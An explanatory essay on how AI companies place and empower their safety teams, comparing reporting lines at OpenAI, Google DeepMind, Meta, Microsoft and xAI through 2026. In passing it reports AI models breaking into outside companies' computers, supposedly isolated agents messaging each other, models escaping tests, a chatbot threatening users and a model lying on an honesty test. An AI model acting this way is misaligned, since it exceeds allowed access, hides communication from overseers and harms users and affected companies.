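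Musk is right that a company can use a powerless safety department to reassure the public, but it could also solve that problem by giving the department some power. Mowshowitz agrees that everyone should feel responsible for safety, but argues that a company still needs a dedicated team, as it does for security or recruiting. He also disputes Musk's examples, pointing out that SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams and that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team. The Tesla team is a weaker rebuttal, since such teams mostly protect workers, not drivers. SpaceX's Dragon capsule is a poor example for Musk in any case, because the astronauts did not have to rely on SpaceX's engineers alone. NASA reviewed and certified the capsule before using it for regular crew flights.

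Making safety everyone's job can only work if employees dare to object. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). An engineer with a complaint about his own manager has fewer places to take it if the company has no safety head. Employees also notice what the chief executive praises. In February 2026, Musk told xAI's staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," as Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported.

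xAI is a poor test of the idea, even so. It has advertised for a safety operations manager, so it had not entirely done without safety jobs. In March Musk said he was rebuilding the company from the ground up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, which makes it hard to blame any one failing on the missing department.

### What embedding can lose

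When a company divides safety work by subject, each group may find a model acceptable even though the model's combined abilities are dangerous. A cybersecurity group might find that a model writes good attack code but needs a person to direct it. Another group, which doesn't test the model on attacks, might find that it can plan and work alone for days. Together, these results suggest that the model could run an attack by itself. Someone has to read both reports and have the time to order a combined test.

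A central head or committee can combine the findings it receives from embedded safety staff. OpenAI has put governance of catastrophic risks under its Safety Advisory Group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The group still depends on embedded staff to recognize which findings are worth sending.

Embedded staff may also drift towards the work their host team values. If a product team is late, its safety researcher may spend the month making the model refuse fewer harmless requests, which customers notice, and postpone a test for a rare danger. Reports about other researchers at OpenAI give some idea of the pressure. TechBriefly reported that OpenAI cut or refused funding requests from people working on projects other than language models as it concentrated on ChatGPT. It also quoted a departing employee who complained in a farewell message of a "growing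 tension" between rigorous analysis and informally promoting OpenAI. Neither example concerns safety staff, but they would face the same kind of pressure, and a promise to involve them early would not protect their time.

Responsibility also gets harder to trace. The Next Web noted that OpenAI publicly named the executive over its catastrophic-risk work only when it disputed the report about the Preparedness team. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because a company can publish the name of the person responsible for each kind of risk and require whoever accepts the risk of a launch to sign for it.

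### Two reporting lines

Some companies try to get both advantages by giving embedded staff two managers. A safety researcher sits with the team that trains the model and takes daily direction from its manager, but the head of safety decides her pay and promotion. Managers often call the stronger link a solid line and the weaker one a dotted line. The labels matter less than who makes each decision. An arrangement that favors independence might look like this:

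| Decision | Host team's manager | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks and attendance at meetings | Decides | Can object if safety work loses its time |
| Which safety tests a model must pass | Comments | Decides |
| Pay, promotion and dismissal | Comments | Decides |
| A dispute the two can't settle | Argues for one side | Argues for the other, before someone senior to both |

If the host team's manager controls pay instead, the researcher still has someone to call for advice but has much more to lose by objecting. Many software companies use this weaker form for security. One engineer on each product team spends part of the week as its "security champion" and takes difficult questions to a central group. Spreading knowledge this way takes few resources, but the champion's career still depends on the product team.

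The two reporting lines also have to meet at someone senior to the people who want the launch. At OpenAI they meet at Jain's manager, Mia Glaese, who runs research as well as safety. If the head of safety reported to the chief executive and could also go to the board, safety staff could stay embedded in research without research having the final say.

In the earlier example of two reviewers, if having a separate manager set the second one's pay cut his copying from half the time to a tenth, the share of unsafe models that pass would fall from 12% to 5.6%, and he would still know the model as well as before. Nobody has measured whether a change of manager has a similar effect in an AI company. A researcher who has spent two years with a team may side with it out of friendship, whoever sets her pay. Moving people between teams every year or so would reduce this risk, but they would lose some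 of the detailed knowledge that was the reason for embedding them.

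## The case that a company cannot check itself

Some critics argue that an internal safety team can't bind its employer, and that the company keeps it mainly because it helps with reputation, recruitment and relations with government. The chief executive can change who sets an embedded researcher's pay at short notice, and can just as easily cut a separate safety team's budget or remove its right to delay a launch. These critics therefore think the choice between the two designs matters much less than their supporters believe.

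Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion after serving on OpenAI's board, which was then unusually powerful. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business. It answered to the company's mission instead of to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and both women lost their seats. Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate.

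They were describing a dispute they had lost. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for the new board and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, so the episode isn't a clean test of what happens when a safety team objects to a launch. It still weakens the case for relying on a board to back the safety team, because this board had far more formal power than any safety team and couldn't prevent its decision from being reversed. A board also can't stop a launch it doesn't know about, and Toner later said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

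In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It argues that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, allow open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail.

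### How leaders can undo what they set up

A chief executive who creates a safety team can later reassign its head, give its computers to someone else or change its rules. The head therefore has to consider the risk of reassignment before opposing management. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from leading its Preparedness team to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the move. It told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

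A safety team can also continue to exist without the resources it needs. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said when he left that the team had been "struggling for compute".

A company's own rules are the easiest thing for it to change, because it wrote them. Gallagher collected examples for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule did not apply to coding models. A law that makes companies keep their promises can also give them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a second, thinner safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its detailed promises in a document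 that the law did not enforce. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has given an insider's account of the temptation that Schuett predicted a promise to pause would create. He said the policy produced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the promise, saying the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

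An invented example shows how competition produces this result. Two companies each have a model that needs three more months of safety work, and customers will spend $4 billion on the two models. If the companies launch together, now or in three months, they get $2 billion each. If one skips the work and launches first, it gets $3 billion and leaves $1 billion for the other. Skipping the work also risks accidents, which on average cost the company $0.5 billion and everyone else $5 billion. The company's own earnings, after its accident costs, are then:

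| | Its rival does the safety work | Its rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| It does the safety work | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| It skips the safety work | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Skipping the work pays a company $0.5 billion more whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip it and earn $1.5 billion each, although they would have earned $2 billion each if both had done it. A safety team in either company could describe the danger accurately and still lose the argument. A rule that bound both companies would leave them richer, and Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. This result depends on how much of the damage falls on the company. If accidents cost it more than $1 billion on average, it would do the work without any rule.

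### What a company gains from a team it can ignore

A safety team can be valuable to its employer even if it never stops anything. It reassures customers and journalists, and it attracts good researchers, some of whom would otherwise refuse to work on a technology they consider dangerous. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, explains that such people want to work at a leading company because it gives them the best models to study, ample resources and a good position from which to raise the alarm. The company also benefits from their other skills, as OpenAI did with RLHF.

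Governments may be the most important audience for a company's safety work. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that industry self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. Fathom has a stake in this argument because it campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, but the argument is plausible, since a legislator who believes that capable people are already checking the models has less reason to spend time on a bill.

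The companies' own lobbying complicates the argument that they keep safety teams to fend off regulation. OpenAI now says that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asks Congress for mandatory requirements. Critics can reply that the details of those requirements matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a launch, whereas Anthropic proposed days later that the government should be able to block one.

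### For show, or useful while leaders agree?

Critics often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The stronger claim is that leaders never meant safety teams to affect anything important. The weaker claim is that the teams do useful work and sometimes change decisions, but only while leaders agree with them.

Salib considers and rejects the strong claim that OpenAI was "kidding all along". If it had been, its non-profit board, its warnings about extinction and its promise of computing power would have been a performance. He notes that companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger rather than tell customers that the product might kill them. He thinks OpenAI more likely meant what it said and then put profit first. His argument is good but not conclusive, because a company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful that product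 might become.

The strong claim also fits badly with what companies have given up. OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 after safety tests, and academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. One of them, Fazl Barez of Oxford, added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He was in effect accepting the weaker claim, which delays like this one do not refute. When David Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture, a spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, but that still leaves the company to decide when it needs to, which is what the critics object to.

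Staff who leave also tend to describe something closer to the weaker claim. Robinson worked on safety reports for 12 launches over three years, so he probably saw some value in them, but he found it next to impossible to change the company's thinking from inside at the speed it was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on resigning in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but he gave no examples. People who resign are also unrepresentative, because colleagues who won their arguments had less reason to go.

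The weaker claim is hard to disprove, because a chief executive who gives in to the safety team can say afterwards that he agreed all along. Refuting it would take testimony or internal documents showing that a leader wanted to launch, the team objected, and the team won.

### Findings that outsiders could not produce

Defenders of internal teams can argue that insiders are well placed to find problems first. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff at the company "see risks before anyone else". In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) want outside bodies to verify companies' safety but accept that most of the expertise is inside the companies today. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside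 companies months earlier. An outsider would have struggled to discover those break-ins without the records.

The same incidents show how much insiders can miss. Nobody noticed Anthropic's intrusions when they happened. In May, a team at OpenAI saw that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI recognized its own models' part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had made it public.

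A company can also keep its staff's findings secret. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that no policy then in force would have required anyone to tell the public or even the government about that attack. She proposes starting with regular tests of each company's best model, whether or not it has been released. Those tests would still depend on good work by internal staff who know which model that is and how the company uses it.

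### People for regulators to question

Lawmakers can also question a company's safety staff. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September. Two months earlier, Democratic senators had sent Altman detailed questions about OpenAI's safety practices and commitments. Such questions are much easier to write when a company has made specific promises and employs people to keep them.

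Employees may be afraid to answer questions. In a letter to Congress, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups called insiders essential to exposing harm from AI but said they face enormous barriers. The dispute over OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026 has made this concern more pressing. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers said they had acted within their jobs and the rules at the time. In a Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost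 OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they also said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, remaining staff will probably say less to an outside investigator if they are unsure what they may tell him. Twenty House Democrats have since asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

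### Changing a launch without a veto

A reviewer may be able to slow a launch without a veto. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. "Many other times", he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which itself caused a delay. A safety team can also delay a launch by asking an awkward question that takes a week to answer.

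Kolter's committee can in effect refuse approval, though, so executives have good reason to answer its questions. A team that can only advise may still be waiting for answers when the launch goes ahead. Kolter also said the committee had met no pushback. That might mean executives respect its authority, or that it has never asked for something they badly wanted to refuse.

Safety staff also have power because their reputations benefit the company. If a well-known researcher resigns in protest, the company loses some of the reputation it gained by hiring her, so leaders may give way to keep her. Threatening to resign works best for famous people, and following through leaves the team with one fewer person willing to object.

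### Those who think safety already weighs too much

Some people would be glad that leaders can overrule their safety teams. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train large AI models, called Dario Amodei's concerns a "distraction" after Amodei proposed slowing development. Huang added that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face. Huang benefits financially when companies train more models, but liability is a serious alternative to internal checks. In the invented example, a company that had to pay for everyone's losses would face $5.5 billion in accident costs for an extra $1 billion of business, and would do the safety work without a team insisting on it. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

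Other critics call the most extreme warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. Safety staff's careers also depend on there being danger to study, just as product managers' careers depend on launches. Salib considers whether Superalignment's co-leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, were merely defending an obsolete department, and answers that they could easily have found equally well-paid work making AI more capable. That answer is convincing for those two, but less so for a specialist with fewer alternatives.

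Delay also harms people who are hard to identify, such as a patient who would have benefited from a better model six months sooner. In the earlier example, a second independent reviewer wrongly stopped about eleven safe models for every unsafe launch it prevented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio, because a company that delays a model seldom reports whether the worry was justified.

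Regulation might not strike a better balance. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher largely agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she thinks the companies' record disqualifies them from writing the standards too. She would copy American accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

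### Five questions that divide the three views

Supporters of separate teams, of embedded staff and of outside control expect different outcomes when safety and business conflict. Their disagreement depends on five questions, which the companies' records and other industries' experience can help answer.

| Question | Would favor a separate team | Would favor embedding | Would favor the view that no company can check itself |
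|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reporting line change decisions? | Teams outside research and product stop or change launches that embedded staff let through | Embedded staff get more problems fixed, and earlier | Decisions follow the chief executive's wishes under either arrangement |
| Do structures survive commercial pressure? | Teams with their own budget and access to the board last longer than others | Safety work continues inside engineering after a separate team closes | Leaders dissolve teams or rewrite rules of every kind when a competitor gets ahead |
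| Can anyone but the chief executive stop a launch? | A safety head or board committee has stopped one that the chief executive wanted | Staff fix models early enough that hardly anyone needs to stop one | Others have the right on paper, but launches stop only when the chief executive agrees |
| Do promised resources arrive? | They arrive when the safety team controls its own budget | They arrive through the host teams, while separate teams wait | They fail to arrive under either arrangement when products need the same computers |
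| Does independence reduce accidents elsewhere? | Accidents fell where companies had independent safety units of their own | Accidents fell when designers took on safety work, with or without a separate unit | Accidents fell only after outsiders gained legal power to inspect and stop the work |

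## Who safety leaders report to at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

AI companies change their reporting lines often, so any account of who reports to whom needs a date. In August and September 2026, Google replaced the head of its AI laboratory and moved about 90 people who assess its models' risks to another part of the company. Meta has reorganized its AI work several times since 2023, and xAI lost at least two safety leaders within a few weeks.

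### Google DeepMind

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis on August 5, 2026. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and is responsible for Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, as Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Every safety researcher at DeepMind therefore reports to Pichai through at least one manager, Kavukcuoglu, whose main job is to deliver Gemini.

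This was also true under Hassabis, but he was a founder who had cared about the dangers of AGI from the start, and staff with concerns could appeal to him as the person in charge. He is now chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and only advises Kavukcuoglu. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned safety staff in their messages. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a memo about delivering Gemini with "absolute intention and velocity", and reports that the change followed considerable pushback from employees.

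Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on existential risks from AI, according to Farquhar and Shah (2026) in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. It is less clear who manages him. In early 2025 he led the team with Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor, a senior supporter who isn't necessarily the team's manager. An undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, calls her director of AI safety and alignment, which may place her above Shah.

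The team used to avoid Gemini's immediate problems because it thought current models were a poor guide to future ones, but it has since changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a newer group that works with Gemini's engineers to improve how the company trains its models. Other researchers on the team helped build probes, small detectors for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. Probes are hard to add to a working product because they affect many parts of the system that runs it. Shah and Farquhar credit DeepMind's safety framework with getting the company to start such work well before it was needed. This is the team's own account of its influence, but it is a plausible example of safety staff changing a product long before a launch decision.

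Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that such changes are slow because Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running quickly. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and the people who propose them have to show exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else. This is a reason to embed safety researchers in the Gemini team, since outsiders would struggle to show that. But whoever ranks the requirements has a lot of control over how much safety work gets done, and an embedded researcher doesn't get to rank them.

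DeepMind also has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chaired it before the changes of August 2026, according to Google DeepMind. Legg's AGI Safety Council makes recommendations on safety measures (Google DeepMind, April 2025). The company describes both councils as advisory. They may still be useful to a researcher who disagrees with a Gemini manager, because through them the researcher could reach Legg or Ibrahim without that manager's help.

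### Google's responsibility team moves to global affairs

The 90 people Google moved in September came from a different group, the AI responsibility team. They tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says they are now part of global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some feared losing access to the engineers who build Gemini, which would make it harder to know what to test for. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

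Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models. It had given nearly the opposite reason for an earlier move. In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Within two and a half years, Google moved responsibility staff towards the model builders and then away from them, though the two moves may not have involved the same people.

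DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concern that the second move would make the team less independent. The concern is reasonable. The testers now work in a lobbying division, which doesn't gain directly from a launch but does have to defend the company to governments, and a finding that Gemini can help make a biological weapon would make that harder. The testers may also have lost some access to the people who build the models. The move did remove a different conflict of interest, because their pay and promotion no longer depend on the executive who ships Gemini. Their new reporting line to Pichai may be no longer than the old one.

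### Meta

Meta had a Responsible AI team from 2019 until November 2023, when The Information reported that the company was breaking it up. Most of the team moved to the generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. The team had already shrunk in layoffs that year. It had never had much freedom to act, because its proposals required long negotiations with other departments. Meta said that it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company. Without a dedicated team, it was harder for outsiders to check whether Meta did so.

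Mark Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work again on June 30, 2025, when he created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Wang soon divided the lab into four units, none of them a safety unit. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* lists them as a small group for large models, the long-standing research lab FAIR, a product research unit and an infrastructure team.

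Meta has hired safety specialists. Summer Yue came from Scale AI to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), and by February 2026 press reports were calling her a director of alignment. In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo from Virtue AI, an AI security start-up. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Li and Song answer to Nat Friedman, who leads the laboratory with Wang, while Koyejo answers to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Splitting the three between two managers looks like embedding safety staff without a strong central head.

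Wang reports to Zuckerberg, and Mann and Huang's organization chart, *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, shows nearly 30 people reporting directly to Wang in January 2026. A safety director among them would have had only Wang between her and the chief executive. But meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take Wang nearly 15 hours. He may also have less influence than his title suggests. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* describes reports that Zuckerberg was creating an engineering organization that would reduce Wang's role.

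### Microsoft

In March 2023 Microsoft closed what was left of its Ethics and Society team. Platformer reported that the remaining members lost their jobs in company-wide layoffs. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI.

In one of its last disputes, the team gave advice and someone else decided what to do with it. Its members warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. They suggested ways to prevent this. Platformer reported that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

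Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, led its Office of Responsible AI in 2025. The office is part of the legal and public-policy department under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who does not run a product and reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Crampton was therefore at least two levels below Nadella. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also led a council on responsible AI, and a board committee oversaw the company's responsible AI policies. Sarah Bird separately led engineering work on safety tools for Microsoft's products and customers.

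This arrangement is closer than Google's to a separate department with specialists in the product teams. It developed while Microsoft mostly sold other companies' models, especially OpenAI's, but Microsoft has since begun training large models of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who had pressed Google to create DeepMind's ethics board, has led the Microsoft AI division since March 2024 and reports to Nadella. In November 2025 he formed a superintelligence team under his own leadership and said he wanted very capable AI that stays under human control. This makes him responsible for both building the models and restraining them, however sincere his promise may be. Crampton's office writes rules that apply to his division, and the hard test will come when one of them would delay a model he wants to release.

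### xAI

xAI named a safety adviser when it launched in July 2023. He was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, so he had almost no financial reason to favor a launch. An adviser who works mainly elsewhere, though, has no staff of his own inside the company and sees what it chooses to show him.

In January 2026 CNN reported that several safety managers at xAI had recently said they were leaving, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety after the first stage of training. They didn't give reasons. At the time, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualized images of real people, including children, and xAI limited the feature after governments protested. CNN also reported that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok.

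It is unclear who took over from Stark and Mu. In its August 2025 safety framework, xAI said it would assign owners to particular risks, but an owner can be an engineer with many other duties. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but Musk runs SpaceX too, so the purchase didn't put anyone above him who might take a safety manager's side. There have probably always been few managers between xAI's staff and Musk, but that is little help to a safety manager who disagrees with him and has nobody else to go to.

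### What a title leaves out

Executives with similar titles can have very different jobs. Crampton's job covers almost any use of AI at Microsoft, while Shah's team concentrates on severe harm from more capable systems. Yue's title refers only to alignment.

Companies seldom publish a safety team's budget, so outsiders usually have to judge its resources by headcount. Microsoft said in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Google's responsibility team had about 90 people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies count different kinds of work and Google has many other safety staff. Headcount also doesn't show whether a safety leader can spend money or assign engineers without a product manager's approval.

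A say in launch decisions matters more than headcount, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, the company's chief ethicist was among the people who had approved the rules, and that approval may even have reassured the others who signed.

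At Microsoft, staff send a recommendation to the executives who decide whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. Shah told Wiblin that Google tests every model for present-day harms, such as helping people write suicide notes, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". A rule like this can give a safety team substantial influence, even if its leader has no vote, if the team helps decide which numbers are bad enough. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has a more direct role because he approves launches himself.

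Protection against dismissal appears to be the weakest part of these jobs. American companies can usually dismiss an executive without giving a reason. British law lets DeepMind's longer-serving London staff challenge an unfair dismissal, but those who win usually get money and rarely get their jobs back. European privacy law gives data protection officers stronger protection. They must report to the highest level of management, and the company may not instruct them how to do their work or dismiss them for doing it. The AI companies that employ such officers could promise the same protections to whoever judges their models' safety.

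| Company | Safety role and date | Reports to | People between the role and the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment (July 2026) | Unclear; Shane Legg was the team's sponsor in early 2025 | At least one: Koray Kavukcuoglu, from August 2026 |
| Google | AI responsibility team (September 2026) | Global affairs | Probably at least one |
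| Meta | Summer Yue, director of alignment (February 2026) | Unclear; she works in Alexandr Wang's laboratory | At least one |
| Meta | Bo Li and Dawn Song (June 2026) | Nat Friedman | At least one |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer (2025) | Brad Smith's department | At least one |
| xAI | Vincent Stark, head of product safety (until about January 2026) | Unclear, as is his successor | Unclear |
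| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety (summer 2026) | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Glaese, and probably Mark Chen |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, responsible scaling officer (since October 2024) | Probably Dario Amodei | Probably none |

### Does placement predict conduct?

xAI seems to support the view that weak safety structures lead to bad conduct. It lost its known safety managers at about the time of Grok's worst public failure. But Musk's opinions could explain both. A chief executive who dislikes restrictions is likely to employ fewer people to impose them and also to release a less restricted product. In that case, giving the same safety managers a better place in the organization might have changed very little.

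Other cases don't fit a simple pattern. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all broken into other companies' computers, although the three companies organize safety in quite different ways. Microsoft still had an Office of Responsible AI with formal review procedures when it launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. These failures also differ in kind, so a reporting line that helps with offensive chatbots may do nothing about models that escape from a test.

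Even a perfect pattern among six companies would be weak evidence that the placement of safety staff affects a company's conduct. Suppose three companies kept safety staff outside research, three kept them inside, and someone ranked all six by conduct. There are 20 ways to choose which three take the top places, so if placement made no difference, the three with separate teams would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. A perfect split in either direction would therefore happen by luck 10% of the time. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures of conduct would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one perfect split. The real companies also don't divide into three and three, since most have some safety staff inside research and some outside it.

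Comparing the same company before and after a change avoids some of these problems. With Google's transfer of its responsibility team, for example, outsiders can check whether later Gemini reports still cover chemical and biological risks in as much detail and whether testers still get models early enough to affect them. But Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of DeepMind only a month before the transfer, with instructions to move fast. If the testing gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the new reporting line or the new boss was responsible.

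## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and July 2026, OpenAI created, closed or divided a safety team, or changed the head of one, at least a dozen times, so outsiders can compare the company at several points in that period. Critics say the company is weakening its own checks. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI grew from a research laboratory into a very large business within a few years, and every part of it was in disorder.

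| Date | What changed | Who led the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI created Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announced Preparedness | Aleksander Madry |
| By December 2023 | Safety Systems took over much of the trust and safety division's work | Lilian Weng |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | John Schulman, as head of alignment research |
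| July 2024 | OpenAI moved Madry to research on reasoning | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| September 2024 | OpenAI created Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI closed AGI Readiness | Several teams took parts of the work |
| November 2024 | Weng left | Johannes Heidecke, as head of safety systems |
| March 2025 | Candela gave up Preparedness | No single named head |
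| February 2026 | OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment | Nobody |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and Heidecke left | Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems |
| By August 2026 | Separate leaders handled each risk that Preparedness had covered | Jain, to whom those leaders report |

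### Three teams in 2023

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Two of the teams, Superalignment and Preparedness, already existed and did other work, so most of the old division's job went to the third, Safety Systems, which was meant to make current models safe to release.

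Superalignment looked furthest ahead and had the most senior leader, Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and, until November 2023, a member of its board. The team gave itself four years to work out how people could control a system whose work they can't reliably check. It planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, examine it carefully, and then have it do alignment research for stronger systems.

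In the team's best-known experiment, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled training examples for GPT-4, many of them incorrectly. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 still performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and better than the model that had labeled its examples. The method worked much less well for predicting which answers people would prefer, the skill that RLHF depends on.

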